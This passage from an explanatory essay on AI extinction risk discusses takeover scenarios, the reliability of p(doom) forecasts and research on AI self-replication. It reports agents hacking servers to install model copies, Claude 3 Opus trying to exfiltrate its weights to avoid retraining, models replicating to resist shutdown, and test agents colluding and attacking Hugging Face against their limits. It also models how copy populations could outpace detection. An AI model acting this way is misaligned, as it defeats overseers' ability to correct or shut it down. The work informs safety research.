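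RAND's conclusion that extinction would have to be intentional doesn't answer this argument, because none of the three scenarios it studied involves a machine industry that expands for its own purposes. Soares's scenario drops RAND's first requirement, the aim of killing everyone, but makes the last one much harder to meet. The AI would have to run mines, factories and power stations without people, and keep building more of them, rather than just keep a few data centres running. Soares points to Elon Musk's plan for robots that build more robots, but CNN notes that Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling his Optimus robot to consumers.

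If such an expansion ran to its end, it would be the most likely of these routes to kill everyone, because even a remote community that could avoid an infection couldn't escape a planet that had become too hot or had lost its farmland. The expansion might also stop short. An AI that cared even slightly about people, or had some use for them, might leave them a small part of the Earth, where they would be alive but permanently disempowered.

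### People using AI to kill

An obedient AI could help a person or government attack others. The Observatory quotes RAND's judgment that a variety of human actors could plausibly carry out an attack with a novel pathogen in the future. Such an attacker wouldn't need an AI that had its own goals or could outlast humanity.

Most attackers, though, have goals that require survivors. A government wants to win a war and a terrorist group wants followers, so both have reason to avoid a weapon that would kill their own side. Someone who did want everyone dead would have the same trouble killing isolated communities as RAND's hypothetical AI, and would probably depend on the society the attack was destroying. Misuse therefore seems more likely to cause a catastrophe than extinction. It could still cause a permanent loss if AI helped make a dictatorship impossible to remove, which Grey and Segerie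 count as an existential outcome.

Misuse and loss of control can overlap. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, told CNN that a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who has a doctorate in microbiology, replied that this would probably fail because biological work depends on many delicate steps. He also thinks existing laws and controls on supplies already work well to keep weapons rare. His argument is strongest against an ordinary attacker with an AI assistant and weaker against an AI that could run many experiments itself, though such an AI would first have to get control of a laboratory.

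### Losing influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control through incremental progress in AI, without a hostile system or a sudden jump in ability. Companies and governments would hand work and decisions to AI because it did them better or more cheaply, and people's influence over the economy and other institutions would shrink. Ordinary people now have some power over employers and governments because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers. They would lose much of that power if machines did the work and produced most of the tax revenue.

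*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of how this could become deadly, in which AI spreads through the economy and displaces people from paid work until they can't afford what they need to survive. But unemployment alone doesn't kill a population, because some people own land, governments can support those without wages, and subsistence farmers barely depend on wages. To kill everyone, the machine economy would also have to take the land and water that people could use to feed themselves. That would be the kind of expansion Soares describes, except that people would already have given up the means of stopping it.

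Gradual disempowerment is therefore more likely to leave people alive but without control than to cause extinction. Many p(doom) estimates include it anyway, as does the question Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers.

If change is gradual, there may never be a day when anyone has an obvious reason to switch the machines off, but people have more time to intervene. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for all assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A financial crisis, a war or an angry electorate could interrupt it. People who are losing their jobs can still vote, at least early on, and whether they act before voting stops mattering depends on politics as much as on technology.

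### How much detail should a scenario need?

Some scientists think these stories are too vague to take seriously as predictions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that it must be possible to disprove a scientific claim. Xing called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving" and said lawmakers need a chain of physical evidence.

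Soares thinks the details don't matter because an AI that had improved itself far beyond human ability would find methods that people can't imagine. The Observatory similarly complains that RAND tried to predict the plans of something much smarter than its researchers, without explaining why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. A chess beginner can likewise predict that she will lose to a grandmaster without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves.

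But she can predict that only because grandmasters have often beaten beginners and both sides start with equal pieces. A grandmaster with only a king can't win, however well she plays. The argument about AI also depends on the starting position: how much an AI could do with the access it has, how quickly people would notice, and how long it could run without them. Soares says the AI he fears could start "from almost nothing", and Xing and Khlaaf want to see support for that claim.

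The chess argument shows that RAND's failure to find an easy method in three areas is only weak evidence that none exists, but it can't justify a high probability of extinction by itself because it doesn't show that there is such a method. A commenter on the Observatory's article made a similar complaint. He accepted that nobody can reason like a superhuman mind, but thought a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, and he asked for one example of a strategy that would work.

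A workable plan for killing everyone would be dangerous to publish, and each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true exactly as described. Larsen has nevertheless tried to describe how it could happen, in the scenarios *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. According to CNN, even his most optimistic version ends with machines taking over at some vague point.

People who think a weaker AI could kill everyone also can't rely on the argument that its methods would be unpredictable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* argues that AI could conceivably cause extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. If so, human researchers should be able to describe how, since they would be at least as clever as the systems involved.

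Sienicki and Sienicki propose testing the intermediate steps, for example by measuring how often people detect a dangerous process in time and how well they can interrupt it. If the results are good, anyone whose scenario depends on those safeguards failing should lower their estimate. Good results would reassure Soares much less, since he expects a superintelligence to hide its goals until it has won.

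## Can these probabilities be trusted or used?

Forecasters have no agreed method for turning evidence about AI into a probability of extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should therefore ignore the published numbers. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable model of how the world works, or a good record on similar questions, but they think none of these works for AI extinction.

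### Past cases and models

Even insurers, who have records of past crashes, must choose which drivers count as similar. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change the estimate of a driver's risk by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from these comparisons whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

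A model can sometimes make up for missing history. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones happen. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Pandemics are harder to model, but HuffPost's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;* (2026) cites a widely used estimate, based on past outbreaks, of a 2–3% chance each year of one as severe as Covid-19.

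Carlsmith's six premises are also a kind of model, but he had to supply every number from his own judgement. Judgements differ a lot, even among people who have studied the subject. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range.

Philip Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that somewhat resembles the asteroid method. Harford describes how AI systems in the project forecast AI-caused disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of the largest disaster at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. People will be able to check the forecasts of small disasters, and might learn something about the large ones from the results. But a small AI disaster, unlike a small asteroid impact, could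 make a bigger one less likely by frightening governments into preventing it.

### What a track record can show

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she rates as 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Checking this takes many forecasts, but human extinction can happen only once.

A 3% forecast of extinction by 2100 implies a 97% chance of survival, and a 0.38% forecast implies 99.62%. If humanity survives, a historian who began with no preference between the two forecasts should be only about 50.7% confident in the lower one. If humanity goes extinct, the 3% forecast will have been closer, but nobody will be alive to score it. Since forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, a forecaster who cared only about her score should answer 0%.

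Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record on other questions doesn't make someone's forecast of extinction by AI credible. They imagine someone who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record wouldn't make them believe her, because elections are too unlike alien landings.

They also argue that ordinary scores can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except that he never gives a probability below 1%. With one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart confidently.

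That number is so large because the true probabilities in their example are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. A test made up entirely of unlikely events would work much better. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happened, she would probably be exaggerating, since that result has only a 5% chance if her forecasts are right. Such a test could identify people who exaggerate rare risks in general. Testing forecasts about AI is harder, because the 300 events would be things like freak storms and bank failures, and someone could forecast those well and still be wrong about AI.

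Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus uses a scoring rule that infinitely penalizes anyone who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to err on the high side. After extinction, though, nobody would be left to apply the penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons for underestimating the risk, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI. Placing the burden there may be reasonable for deciding policy, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high.

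### What people hear when a researcher says 10%

Evan Hubinger's post in September 2026 brought these objections to a much larger audience. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) complained that the public treats a percentage from a senior Anthropic researcher as an expert estimate. Epidemiologists arguing about Covid-19 had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to draw on, and Hubinger had nothing comparable. Gold, a software engineer, wants researchers to describe the dangers without putting a number on them. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that averaging many hunches only produces another one.

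Gold also pointed out that Hubinger finished college in 2019, but a longer career wouldn't have helped him much if no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. The lack of a record is also a problem for people who aren't worried. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has no more data than Hubinger does, but according to HuffPost he has put the chance of an AI apocalypse by 2030 at zero.

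*Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) explains well why the numbers mislead people. Most probabilities people meet in daily life, such as the chance of rain or the odds of surviving an operation, come from an established procedure. If a financial adviser told a client she had a 0.05% chance of losing everything, she would be angry to learn that he had guessed, even if the guess was sincere. Valentine suggests that researchers say there are no good models before giving their number, but admits that people who quote them tend to drop this caveat.

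The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that attention to these forecasts can increase the danger, because frightened people may hand power to whoever promises them safety. This could happen, but it would be a reason to be careful even with a correct forecast.

### Can anyone avoid giving a number?

People who reject these probabilities often make similar judgements themselves. Yann LeCun says any guess is a wild one, but Scribner also quotes him as saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Véliz writes that the predictions differ so much because "we are clueless", but also that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this was about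 a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a limit of around 0.015%.

Anyone making a decision faces the same difficulty. A government that allows a company to train a more powerful model is acting as if the risk is low enough to accept, whether or not a minister writes down a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should reject limits on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that limits would make it worse.

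Refusing to give one exact number is easier to defend. *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's essay on the September debate, distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where there are no past cases to calculate them from. It classes existential threats as uncertainty, but doesn't object to percentages offered as degrees of belief.

Someone this unsure could give a range, such as 0.1% to 10%, and mean that she has no good reason to prefer any number inside it. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. On one version of the idea, she should favour a policy only if it does better than the alternative at every probability in her range. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that suit many different estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. But when the range is wide, this rule often gives no answer about expensive policies,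 where people most want one. She also has to judge where the range should start and end.

Another possibility is to say how likely each level of risk is. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI but prefers to show the whole spread, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. To see why the spread matters, suppose a person thinks there is a 90% chance that AI is easy to control and the risk is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is hard to control and the risk is 30%. Her average is about 3%, though she doesn't think the risk is 3% in either case. The average is the number to use if she has to decide today, but if she can wait, she can see from the spread that it would be very useful to find out how hard AI is to control.

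In autumn 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface clarifying their position. They object to policymakers treating numbers about extinction as though they came from a tested method. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. They think numerical forecasts are usually a good thing, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Someone can accept their objection and still find the numbers useful for explaining her own views.

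### The answers of 241 language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, several times each. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation of the human researchers' answers to the same question was about five times as large.

The models seem to agree, but averaging their answers reduces only the errors that differ from one model to another. If the 241 answers were independent, their standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points would give the average a standard error of 4.6/√241, or about 0.3 points. But if all the models learned from the same mistaken articles, adding another thousand models wouldn't correct the mistake.

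Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating a kind of average of what people have written, shaped by how developers train them to respond. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and the models' training data may well have included the survey question and its published results. Asking 241 models is therefore a bit like asking 241 people who have all read the same newspapers. The AI forecasters in Tetlock's project may have the same weakness.

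Some of the results are harder to explain in this way. The typical model's estimate rose with price, from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Perhaps more capable models assess AI's abilities more accurately, but price is a rough guide to capability, and expensive models may also differ in their training. Newer models gave estimates that were closer together but no higher, and letting models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. One test would be to train a model without any published estimates and see whether it still answers 10%, but nobody has reported doing this.

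### Counting expected deaths

The difference between a small probability and a slightly larger one can matter a great deal when everyone's life is at stake. With 8.3 billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% give:

0.0038 × 8.3 billion ≈ 32 million expected deaths

0.03 × 8.3 billion = 249 million expected deaths

Expected deaths are a way of weighing a risk, calculated by multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of people it would kill. Neither group thinks that extinction by AI would kill 32 million or 249 million people, since it would either kill everyone or not happen.

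The table uses these figures to compare three invented policies. It counts each policy's harms in lives as well as its benefits, because money spent on AI safety can't go to hospitals, and delaying AI could delay new medicines. The last column gives the probability of extinction at which the expected number of lives a policy saves equals the expected number of deaths it causes.

| Policy | Share of the risk it removes | Lives it costs | Lives saved if risk is 0.38% | Lives saved if risk is 3% | Break-even probability |
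|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | 1% | 0.1 million | 0.3 million | 2.5 million | 0.12% |
| Long delay | 50% | 50 million | 16 million | 125 million | 1.2% |
| Permanent ban | 90% | 500 million | 28 million | 224 million | 6.7% |

A government could decide on the testing and the ban without settling the argument between superforecasters and experts, because both estimates make the testing worth its cost and neither justifies the ban. It would have to settle the argument to decide on the delay. A government that accepted these costs but rejected the delay would be acting as if the risk were below 1.2%, even if it refused to give a number. Someone who put the risk at 10% would support all three policies.

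The share of the risk that a policy removes matters as much as the risk itself. If the delay removed only a tenth of a 3% risk, it would save 25 million expected lives and wouldn't be worth 50 million. A p(doom) doesn't include that share, as another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth that people were certain to deflect. The probability of extinction would be close to zero, but people would still need to deflect the asteroid. Some estimates for AI may similarly be low because the forecaster expects governments to act.

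Narayanan and Kapoor object to this way of making decisions. When some people weigh the risk, they count everyone who might ever be born as well as everyone alive today, so even a tiny probability of extinction can outweigh everything else. If extinction would prevent 100 trillion future lives, a one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to 100 million expected lives lost, more than three times the figure above for a 0.38% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God.

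Counting only people alive today avoids that problem, since a one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means 8,300 expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a 1% risk to billions of people still seems to justify drastic measures, and that it would be unwise to change the world based on a guess. In the table, a 1% risk wouldn't quite justify the delay, but the costs there are also guesses.

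They also argue that, even with better numbers, the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Véliz also distrusts the forecasts, but points out that the people who carry most of the risk from AI aren't the ones deciding whether to take it.

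## What would an AI need to copy and sustain itself?

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself. In his design, the machine carries a description of itself. It follows the description to build a new machine, then copies the description, without interpreting it, into the new machine. Without this copy, the new machine would work but couldn't reproduce, because it would have no instructions to follow.

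Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built a tiny language model that copies itself by writing out a 1,791-character program. Running the program trains a new model to write out the same text. Of the first 20 programs the original model wrote, 14 were exact copies. The other six had errors, all of which broke the program. Hintze also asked nine leading AI models to write programs of this kind, and five wrote ones that worked.

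Large models can reproduce much more easily, since any computer can copy their weights exactly at almost no cost. But a copy does nothing until it runs, and running it takes chips, electricity and software that somebody has to pay for. As Hintze points out, living things also rely on their surroundings. A virus reproduces only by using the machinery of the cell it infects, and an AI model depends on the computing industry in a similar way.

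A model that can't reach its own weights could try to train a successor on its own output, but the successor would be much less capable. Hintze tested this with one of the smallest modern language models, with 0.6 billion weights. Two days of training on a rented H200, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, produced a child that kept about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing on a set of standard tests. The child copied the program for making further children almost perfectly but lost much of its parent's knowledge. This method is far too expensive today for a large model.

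Exact copying also prevents evolution, because natural selection needs inherited differences. In another experiment, Hintze let populations of tiny models copy their own weights with random changes. At the highest rate of change, most died out, but in twelve populations an error switched off the changes, and the models made perfect copies from then on. An AI that spread by copying its file would therefore stay the same unless it deliberately rewrote itself, which the next section covers.

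### Five requirements

The evaluation group METR gave an early definition of what an AI would have to do to survive on its own. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called it "autonomous replication and adaptation". Such a system could make money, use it to get more computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself, and change its approach when a plan failed. With the weights and the ability to survive opposition added, autonomous replication has five main requirements:

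1. Access to the weights. Companies guard the weights of their best models, but anyone can download an open-weight model.
2. Hardware with enough memory to run them.
3. Money to rent that hardware, or some way of using it without paying.
4. A working installation. The copy has to run, respond and be able to act, and it can't depend on the original.
5. Persistence. Enough copies have to keep running when people try to shut them down.

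Kinniment and colleagues' definition doesn't require an AI to steal its own weights, because a person might leak or steal them first. The definition is therefore useful for judging what could happen after a theft, but a system could meet it and still be unable to escape from a well-guarded company.

An AI that meets all five requirements might never try to replicate. Most of the evidence so far concerns ability, because researchers usually tell the AI to copy itself and then see how far it gets.

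### The first tests

In 2023, METR's researchers built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each 12 tasks. The easiest was finding a password in a computer's files, and the hardest included retraining a small language model to handle longer texts. When an agent refused a task, the researchers overrode the refusal because they were testing its ability rather than its willingness.

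The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but failed when something unexpected happened. One agent, asked to deceive a student who had agreed to take part, researched a different person with the same name. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from able to replicate in the real world, but warned that their tests couldn't rule out this ability in the next generation of models.

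In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI could already copy itself. They gave two open-weight models tools for operating a computer and told them to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end and no human had helped. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 9 of 10. In one failed trial, the model shut down the program it was running on.

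The researchers used open-weight models because a copy of an agent based on OpenAI's models, for example, would still send its requests to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could then switch off both the original and the copy.

A LessWrong post, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, criticised the claim. It argued that ten trials per model are very few: with 5 successes in 10, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The task was also fairly trivial, since it took roughly 30 steps of copying files, starting programs and fixing errors, which language models already did well. The researchers had supplied the weights, hardware and electricity, so the AI had to meet only one of the five requirements, the working installation. The post accepted that the systems had copied themselves but said they did not meet METR's definition, which requires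 an AI to earn money and buy computing power.

The Fudan team also reported that a system had copied itself to avoid being shut down. But the researchers had added code with an instruction to replicate as soon as someone tried to stop the system. The result suggests that a person could build an AI that is hard to switch off, but it is little evidence that an AI would resist shutdown on its own initiative.

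Three months later, a larger study by Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 systems and found that 11 could copy themselves to a device they had access to. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested more capable models and reported that these models posed little risk of replicating. The companies tested separate sub-tasks and published too little about the tools they gave the models for anyone to repeat the work, so it is hard to say how far the results conflict.

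### RepliBench

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a wider range of skills. Its RepliBench, published in 2025, has 20 groups of tasks that cover obtaining weights, money and computing power, installing a copy, and keeping access to the machine it runs on. In one task the AI has to buy computing power from a cloud company, and in another it has to pass the identity checks that banks and similar firms use.

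AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes rapid improvement on 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The leading models did best at getting money and computing power, and had more trouble installing copies and keeping them running.

An AI's chance of replicating can be much lower or higher than its success rate on separate tasks, depending on how many tries it gets. Suppose it must pass four stages, with a 60% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With one try per stage, its chance of passing all four is 0.6⁴, or 13%. With three tries per stage, its chance of passing each stage rises to 94%, and its chance of passing all four rises to 77%. But a failed attempt to open a bank account or enter a server may alert someone. How often an AI can fail without being stopped is therefore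 about as important as its success rate, and RepliBench doesn't measure it.

AISI also simplified the tasks, and thinks models at the time were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try without being told to.

### Breaking in and copying

In May 2026, Palisade Research, the nonprofit that filmed the interviews with AI company staff, published a test that combined several of these stages. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. The researchers used their own servers and deliberately gave each one a security flaw.

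Open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and have no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model instead. The table gives the results for six of the ten models. The researchers left out runs in which the model refused the task, but the last column counts those runs as failures.

| Model | Weights it copied | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
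|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | another model's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | another model's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | another model's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | another model's | 33% | 15% |

The Claude models improved mostly at the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 got full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Claude Opus 4.5 also broke in every time and produced a working copy in 6 of 37 runs. The servers were weakly defended and easy for these models to get into, but moving a very large file and making it run was hard until Opus 4.6. AISI had found the same weakness in installation a year earlier.

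Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a server in the United States, the new copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped the experiment.

Replicating on the real internet would be a good deal harder. The test servers had no defences beyond the flawed software itself, stored passwords where an intruder could find them, and had the expensive chips that large models need, which few servers on the internet have. The researchers also told the agents which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the test is probably finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable, but they didn't test this.

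The eleven sceptics of 2023 said they would worry more if an AI could both copy itself and avoid being shut down. Palisade showed only that an AI could copy itself, since nobody was trying to stop the copies. A sceptic who had thought even copying very unlikely by 2030 should still worry somewhat more.

### Would an AI try?

Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as the models' ability rose. Researchers have seen attempts in situations they designed to provoke them. In one experiment, they trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the chance, it tried to copy its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. In another experiment, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they controlled a computer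 cluster and their services came under pressure.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher version of that second test, in which an automated process keeps shutting down the agent's services to free up resources. An agent told to keep a service running might start extra copies even if it had no general goal of surviving. Many engineers would do the same with ordinary software. Replication can therefore be hard to distinguish from diligent maintenance, and the difference often depends on whether the agent ignored a limit that somebody had set.

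The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that agents will sometimes ignore such limits outside an experiment about replication. OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking tasks when they broke into Hugging Face's real servers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test awarded points. No one had asked them to attack Hugging Face or to work together on it.

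This attack is stronger evidence about unsanctioned action than any of the tests above, because the victim was a real company with real defences. But it doesn't show that the agents could replicate, because OpenAI had started them itself, and breaking into a server doesn't give an agent a copy of its weights or a machine that will keep running them after its developer intervenes. The attack makes it more plausible that a system able to replicate would do so without permission, perhaps as a step towards a goal as trivial as a test score. It is much weaker evidence about whether today's systems could keep themselves going afterwards.

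In a 2026 study quoted in Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, METR expects the robustness of "rogue deployments", in which AI runs without permission, "to increase substantially in the coming months". According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy no longer treats self-replication as a reason for stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a category that can't hold up a model's release.

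### What one copy costs

The hardware a copy needs depends mostly on the size of the model. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes up 1.05 terabytes if each parameter takes one byte, and the chips that run it have to hold all of this in their own fast memory. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of this memory, so the model needs eight chips. Together they hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 78 gigabytes for working space, such as the model's record of the text it is processing.

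Hintze says renting one H200 for two days costs $100 to $200. At that rate, eight would cost $400 to $800 a day, or $12,000 to $24,000 for 30 days. A model as small as Qwen3.6-27B can run on a single A100, an older chip that Air and colleagues price at $1 to $2 an hour. Renting one for 30 days would cost $720 to $1,440.

A copy that could do the work of a well-paid programmer might earn enough to cover even the higher computing bills. It would need customers, a way to receive payments, and a way to avoid attracting attention. If it stole computing power instead, it would avoid the bill but have to find suitable machines, and their owners would have a reason to look for whoever was using them.

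Researchers disagree about how easy such copies would be to detect. Hintze thinks current models are so large that one spreading covertly would be easy to spot. Air and colleagues are less confident, because companies move large model files and run them on rented chips all the time. The two views partly concern models of different sizes, and a trillion-parameter model on eight of the most sought-after chips is easier to notice than a 27-billion-parameter model on one.

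*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold every year. At that rate, work that needs $12,000 to $24,000 of computing a month today would need about $190 to $375 in three years. Only a factor of about 1.5 a year comes from better hardware, and the rest comes from more efficient software, including smaller models that do the work of larger ones. An AI that kept copying the same 1.05-terabyte file would benefit mainly from the hardware, so its monthly cost would fall to between about $3,600 and $7,100 over the same period. To get the full saving, it would have to move its work to a more efficient model, and it might then no longer be the same AI in any important sense.

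### When a population grows

A population of copies grows only if new copies start faster than people shut old ones down. Suppose that, on average, each copy starts a new one every 30 days and runs for 20 days before somebody stops it. Each copy will then start an average of about 0.67 new copies in its lifetime, so the population shrinks. Epidemiologists use a similar number for diseases, which die out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average.

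If each copy starts *b* new copies per day and lasts *L* days on average, a population that begins with *N*₀ copies will have on average

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × e^((*b* − 1/*L*)*t*)

copies after *t* days. The table applies this to 1,000 copies.

| New copy every | Average life | New copies per lifetime | After 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20 days | 0.67 | 220 | 2 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
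| 30 days | 40 days | 1.33 | 2,100 | 21,000 |
| 15 days | 20 days | 1.33 | 4,500 | 440,000 |

Small changes in how quickly people respond determine whether the copies die out or spread out of control. Defenders can stop the spread without finding every copy at once, as long as they keep the average life of a copy shorter than the time it takes to start a new one. They can do this by finding copies sooner or by making hardware harder to get.

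The last figure in the table also shows why such growth couldn't last. If each copy were the trillion-parameter model, 440,000 copies would need 3.5 million H200s and cost at least $5 billion a month. Long before that, the copies would compete with each other for chips and customers, and each new one would take longer to start.

In the Palisade test, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, counted from when the agent already had a suitable and badly defended server in front of it. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days before an organisation detects an intruder, and a copy that made another every hour for that long would make 240. The real number would probably be lower, because most of the time between copies would go into finding the next machine or earning the money to rent it.

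The formula assumes that copies disappear independently of one another. Real copies would share the same software and habits, so whoever learned to recognise one could recognise many, and a cloud company could close all their accounts on the same day. But a growing population can recover from a handful of survivors. In the third row of the table, the line of a single remaining copy has a 75% chance of dying out by bad luck (1/(*bL*), or 30/40). The lines of ten remaining copies would all die out only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

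An AI's ability to copy itself matters to the risk of extinction mainly because, if thousands of copies ran in many countries under false names, people might never be sure they had stopped them all. But those copies would still use chips and electricity that people supply.

### From copying files to copying factories

Chips wear out. If a tenth of the working chips in a data centre failed every year and nobody replaced them, about 35% would be left after ten years (0.9¹⁰). An AI that met RAND's requirement of running without human maintainers would have to control machines that could make and repair chips, power stations and more machines. Because this equipment can't be copied like a file, the AI would face the problem that von Neumann started with.

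A 1980 NASA summer study sketched an automated factory that would land on the Moon, mine the soil and build more factories like itself. The first factory, called a seed, would weigh about 100 tonnes and take about a year to copy itself.

The study's central idea was closure. A self-replicating factory has complete closure if it can supply all the materials, parts, energy and information needed to make another one. If it lacks even one essential part, however small, it depends on somebody else.

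Self-copying factories can multiply only as fast as they receive the parts they can't make. Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 96 tonnes of its successor, and the remaining 4 tonnes, mostly electronics, come from Earth. If the number of factories doubles every year, starting from one, there will be 16 after four years, and the next doubling will need 64 tonnes of these parts. If Earth can send only 40 tonnes a year, the factories can add at most ten a year from then on, and none if the shipments stop. For present-day industry, the limiting parts would very likely be chips.

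In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar apply the idea to the whole economy. They argue that if AI did all the mental work and robots all the physical work, factories and robots could build a copy of themselves about once a year with existing physical technology. The world economy grows at about 3% a year, so it takes about 23 years to double. If automated industry doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times larger after ten years.

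We can't use that estimate to predict when full automation will arrive, because it only describes what might happen afterward. A yearly doubling also requires every essential part of the economy to keep up. A new factory for advanced chips usually takes at least two years to build and equip. AI might shorten this by planning better and running construction day and night, but if chip production took three years to double, robots that needed new chips couldn't double every year for long. We also can't use progress in software to predict how soon robots will do the work. Genewein and colleagues forecast very rapid growth in computing but leave robotics out of their forecasts.

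### Where people are still needed

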